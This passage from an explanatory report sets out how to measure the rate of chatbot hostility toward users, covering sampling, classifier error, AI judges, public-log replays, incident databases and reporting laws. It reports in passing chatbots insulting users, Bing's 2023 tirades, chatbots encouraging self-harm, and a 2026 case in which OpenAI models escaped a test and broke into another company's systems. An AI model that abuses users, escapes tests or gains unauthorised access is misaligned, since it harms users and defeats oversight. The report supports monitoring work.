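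Users who insulted the chatbot got their problem solved 24% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. In *Stop swearing at ChatGPT*, Caddy (2026) presented such research as a sign that rudeness could be making the answers worse. This is possible, since several of the models that Guey and colleagues tested stopped working under abuse. But people also swear more when the chatbot can't solve their problem, which would produce the same gap.

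Users may also provoke chatbots more or less often for reasons unrelated to the models. An Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids sustained and needless abuse of Claude. If users obey it, Claude will face less provocation, and its hostile replies could become rarer even if its training doesn't change.

### From the experiments to ordinary use

In 2025, researchers could still get hostile text from a mainstream assistant by having it speak for someone in an escalating quarrel. In another experiment, in July 2026, sustained abuse changed how most of the leading models behaved. Neither experiment measured how often an assistant insults a user who has insulted it.

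Estimating an everyday rate from an experiment also requires knowing what share of real conversations reach the same point. In Guey and colleagues' scripts, 16% of the final replies ended the conversation. At that rate, if one real conversation in 10,000 escalated similarly, there would be 16 such endings per million conversations, and if one in 100,000 did, there would be 1.6. Nobody has published that share. Zeng and colleagues counted abusive messages and Searchable counted abusive users, but neither figure shows how many people keep up the abuse for several messages in a row.

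Real quarrels also differ from the scripts. Guey and colleagues' simulated user became abusive no matter how good the help was, whereas real users mostly become abusive after a mistake, when the assistant may already be apologising or repeating itself. The script also continued after an assistant had ended the conversation. Four conversations were ended by a model on the fourth turn, but the script then sent another abusive message, which a real user might never have sent, and only one of the four ended the same way on the fifth turn.

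Guey and colleagues also reached the models through a programming interface and added no standing instructions, so the models differed somewhat from the ones the public uses. Consumer apps add their own instructions, which can matter a great deal, as they did for Grok in July 2025.

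## What a fair measure of frequency would need

A fair measure of how often an assistant insults its users would count the hostile replies in random samples of its real conversations from different years, using the same method each time. Only the companies that run the assistants hold these conversations, and none of them has published such a count. Epidemiologists and social media companies already measure comparable things, so most of the methods exist, and the main difficulty is how rare hostile replies are.

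### Fixing the question

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend writing a "monitoring question" before counting anything. This question should specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and what period the count covers. For unprovoked hostility, it could be, "Among conversations with a given assistant in which the user neither abused it nor asked for abuse, how many per year contain a reply that threatens, insults or demeans the user?"

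A fair measure of provoked hostility would divide the number of hostile replies by the number of conversations in which the user was abusive. If researchers divided by all conversations instead, an assistant would seem to improve whenever its users became more polite. For requested hostility, the useful figure is the share of such requests the assistant agrees to, though a developer may not want that share to be low.

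Graders also need a severity scale, with a separate count for each grade. The lowest grade might cover replies like "Get lost", the middle one a paragraph of contempt, and the highest a threat or a message telling the user to die. If training had turned long tirades into occasional snappish remarks, a single total might stay flat even though the behaviour that alarmed people in 2023 had almost disappeared.

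Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers to calculate that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That number grew by two thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates that assume every chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate fell. Nobody could make the same calculation for hostility toward users, because OpenAI's published harassment rates include abuse of third parties.

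### How many conversations it takes

Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a hostile reply in one year, and half as many do in a later year. The standard formula for comparing two small rates is:

conversations needed in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The result is 7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005², or about 4.7 million conversations in each period. About 47 conversations in the first period and about 24 in the second would contain a hostile reply.

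| Starting rate | To detect a fall of 20% | To detect a halving | To detect a fall of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 470,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 million | 4.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 350 million | 47 million | 15 million |

The largest sample in OpenAI's study of live traffic had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At the middle rate, about seven of them would be hostile. But 4.7 million conversations is a small number for OpenAI. It would be about 1% of one day's ChatGPT conversations in mid-2025, if the 2.5 billion daily messages came in conversations with five user messages each.

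Taking all the sampled conversations from one day would be a mistake, because misbehaviour rates can swing from week to week under a single model. The GPT-5.4 sample that Williams and colleagues used covered only two weeks in March 2026. A fair sample would cover the whole year. The company would also have to publish its total number of conversations, so that readers could work out the number of hostile replies from the rate.

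Breaking the rate down by product or severity requires even more conversations. Users move between assistants, so each product needs its own rate, and five products would need five samples of 4.7 million conversations. If one hostile reply in ten belongs to the highest severity grade, detecting a halving in that grade alone would take about 47 million.

Long conversations should be measured separately because they are scarce. Microsoft said in 2023 that about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. Suppose hostile replies occur in 20 of every 100,000 long conversations and in 0.8 of every 100,000 others. The overall rate is then about 1 in 100,000. A new model that halved hostility in long conversations would lower the overall rate by only 10%, and a sample of 4.7 million would almost certainly be too small to detect that change. Researchers should therefore sample long conversations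 more heavily, report them separately, and weight them by their actual share of conversations when calculating the overall rate.

### Finding the hostile replies

People can't read 4.7 million conversations, so a classifier has to screen them first. Suppose it catches 90% of hostile conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. If 100 out of 10 million conversations were hostile, it would catch 90 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flags (90 of 10,090) would be correct.

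Counting flags would overstate the rate of hostile conversations about a hundredfold, and the count would barely change if the true rate halved. If hostile conversations fell from 100 to 50, flags would fall from 10,090 to 10,045, less than half a percent. A slight change in what people talk about could easily cancel that drop.

People therefore have to check the flags. If the classifier misses 10% of hostile replies, the sample must grow to about 5.2 million conversations to find as many as in the calculation above, and it would produce about 5,200 false flags. At three minutes each, one person could read these in 260 hours. Having three people read each one and taking the majority view would take 780 hours.

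A statistical correction looks like a cheaper alternative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, have people label a small calibration set, which shows how often an AI judge errs in each direction, and then adjust the judge's overall figure:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

The confidence intervals also include the uncertainty in the two error rates. The method works well for common outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled replies are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The method is unworkable for hostile replies. If the false-positive rate is about 0.1%, people would have to label about 38 million harmless conversations to estimate it to within 1 in 100,000, and an error of that size would still be as large as the hostile rate.

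To compare years, researchers need a separate human check of each year's flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. A 2026 judge may well make different errors on a 2023 model's replies than on a newer model's. If the definition or the judge changes, researchers should grade the earlier years again.

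Reading the flagged conversations cannot uncover hostile replies that the classifier missed. The maintainer of *sharetrawl*, the public log of shared conversations, had a stronger model check 2,000 conversations that the first screening had not flagged. It flagged one, or 0.05%. That share is negligible compared with the 6% of conversations that the screening flagged, but it is 50 times a rate of 1 in 100,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in multi-turn service conversations. The paper concludes that nothing about the true rate can be inferred from a flag rate near zero.

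Researchers can test the classifier by planting known hostile replies in the sample and counting how many it finds. These should include politely worded contempt, since a test made up of swear words would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

Pinterest runs this kind of measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given rule. The system samples popular and suspicious items more often and corrects for this in the estimate, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. A language model labels the items and experts check its work. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags wrong, so Pinterest tunes its labelling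 mainly to avoid false positives.

Weighted sampling would also reduce the grading needed for chatbot conversations, but it is risky when cases are this rare. Suppose a scoring program puts 38 of the 47 hostile conversations into a suspicious group of 47,000. Graders could then check that group and 1 in 100 of the others, about 93,500 conversations instead of 4.7 million. Usually they would find none of the remaining nine and estimate a total of 38. About one time in twelve they would find one, count it as 100, and estimate 138. The average over many attempts would be right, but a company gets only one attempt a year.

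### Whether public logs can replace private ones

Outsiders who can't sample private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well this works in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a log of free ChatGPT use collected in 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They used an AI judge to check the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, then used OpenAI's private data to compare the results with the rates in each model's real traffic.

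The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still separate common failures from rare ones, because the most common kinds of misbehaviour were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each kind of misbehaviour, once using WildChat and once using real traffic. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, swapping the best and third-best of five models gives a correlation of 0.6. In a version of the test with three models, Williams and colleagues found that they could correctly pick the better of two models 63.9% of the time using WildChat, compared with 50% for guessing.

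So a public log can put models in a rough order, but its errors could easily hide a halving of the rate. If it overestimated every model's rate threefold, the errors would cancel and the halving would still be visible. But suppose the true rate fell from 4 to 2 per 100,000, and the log was accurate for the old model and three times too high for the new one. The estimates would be 4 and 6, and the halving would look like a 50% increase. The modest rank correlation suggests that the errors vary from model to model. ChatGPT's live harassment rates differed by a factor of only 2.2 across four versions of GPT-5, which is less than WildChat's typical error.

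The number of conversations is also too small. If 1 in 100,000 conversations drew a hostile reply, a replay of 100,000 conversations would produce one on average, and none 37% of the time.

Another weakness is that most WildChat conversations are short. About 67% of those in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were just a single greeting. The replay adds only one reply to each conversation, so it could easily miss hostility that builds over many turns, as Bing's did.

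Replays at least make it possible to compare companies, which is hard to do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and for these the replay and Petri rankings were almost identical. Insults are too rare to have had much influence on either ranking. An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Switching judges hardly changed the order, but the second judge was also from OpenAI.

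### Rerunning older models

Researchers could use the same approach to compare years by giving identical conversations to a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Any difference would then come from the models, not their users. The graders should not know which model wrote which reply, and many of the conversations should be long.

The companies would have to make their old models available again, since outsiders can run only those whose weights are public. They would also need the old instructions and filters, because the model alone might behave quite differently from the Bing chatbot of February 2023, which Microsoft changed within days.

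Even a current product is hard to rebuild accurately. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4 and still didn't reproduce all its live rates. They calculated that a perfect copy of the product would have cut their largest forecasting error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. A reconstruction of a three-year-old product would probably be less faithful.

Long conversations could be tested in two ways. Both models could continue the same transcript, which keeps the conversation the same for both, but then neither is responding to its own earlier replies. Or a simulated user could talk to each model from the start, which allows hostility to build as it did with Bing's chatbot, but the user is artificial. It would be sensible to use both methods.

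### Correcting the counts of reported cases

Since no proper sample exists, researchers have tried to learn more from incident databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed methods from disease surveillance in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They adjusted incident counts for reporting delays, divided them by a measure of use and, where needed, allowed for changes in media attention, for example with Google search data.

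They could test this with driverless cars, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four driverless-car incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion, the two sources matched 15% of the time, against 10% expected by chance.

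Some of this mismatch comes from scope. The database also covers other states, and crashes that make the news differ from minor ones such as a scraped bumper. But viral cases differ from ordinary rude replies in the same way, so the result suggests that inferring a rate from viral cases would be unreliable. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the calculations were inadequate by themselves and needed expert interpretation. Experts on hostile chatbots would have a handful of cases a year and no official count to compare them with.

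Researchers can also estimate missed cases from the overlap between databases. If one list has 10 cases, another has 12, and 6 appear on both, the second list includes 60% of the cases on the first. If it includes 60% of all cases, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so 4 are missing from both.

Such corrections can change a comparison as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied one to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those deployed to the war, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 among the rest, which widened the estimated gap between the groups. Correcting for unrecorded chatbot incidents could also change the comparison between two years if more went unrecorded in one of them.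 *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a related method that can estimate the missing incidents separately for each period.

The simple version assumes that the lists find cases independently, but the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on the press. The monitor has both of Yuanbao's outbursts and the database appears to have one of them, so the formula gives 2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 2 cases in total, with none missing. That estimate can't be trusted, because replies that no reporter covered would be missing from both lists, however many there were. A better pair would be users' complaints inside an app and a classifier's flags from the same conversations. Even these would overlap too much, because crude insults are the easiest for both to catch, so the estimate would still be too low.

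### What companies have to report

No current law appears to require a company to report that its chatbot insulted someone. The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act cover "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act's definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and the authorities don't have to publish the reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the rules may not cover even some future incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. If they are right, the rules are unlikely to cover an insult.

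California's law applies to a few large developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and also covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy would not have met these thresholds, and the public would not have seen a report if it had.

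In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI. The consumer protection agency could act against a company that misrepresented its product's safety, which might include falsely claiming that a chatbot rarely abuses people. A bill introduced in June would require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, but the examples in InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) are models that evade control, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

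Lowering the reporting thresholds to include insults would not produce a rate, because companies would report only the cases they noticed, and those that looked hardest would appear to have the rudest chatbots. The EU's rules on monitoring AI after release are more promising. They require providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful models to collect and analyse data on how their products behave, but don't specify a method. Regulators could ask for a yearly rate of hostile replies, estimated from a random sample.

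### Privacy and cost

An outside auditor could produce such a rate without publishing anyone's conversations. The auditor would set the definition and the sampling rules, the company would run the classifier on its own machines, and the auditor's staff would read the flagged conversations there. The published report would contain only the counts, the amount of use, the estimated error rates, and the results by product, conversation length and severity.

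In the example above, people would read about 5,200 of 5.2 million conversations, or 0.1%. That is a small intrusion overall, but those conversations would include some of the angriest and most personal ones, and someone describing their divorce may still be identifiable after names are removed. Leaving out users who object would protect them but make the sample less representative. That seems acceptable if the company reports how many conversations it excluded.

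Publishing the conversations would let anyone check the work, but it is much worse for privacy and doesn't guarantee a stable record. The maintainer of *sharetrawl* removes conversations on request, including from earlier versions. This is right for the people concerned, but a researcher returning a year later couldn't be sure of testing the same conversations.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Assuming half a cent per conversation, screening 5.2 million conversations would cost $26,000, and the reading would take several hundred hours. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model for labelling cut Pinterest's costs by more than 90% compared with human review alone.

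Companies have a stronger reason to keep the results private, because the first to publish a rate of hostile conversations would get the headlines even if its rivals were worse. If ChatGPT handles 500 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 5,000 hostile conversations a day. Pinterest has measured violations daily for over a year but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive rules confidential. A requirement to publish that applied to every large assistant at once would remove the disadvantage of going first.
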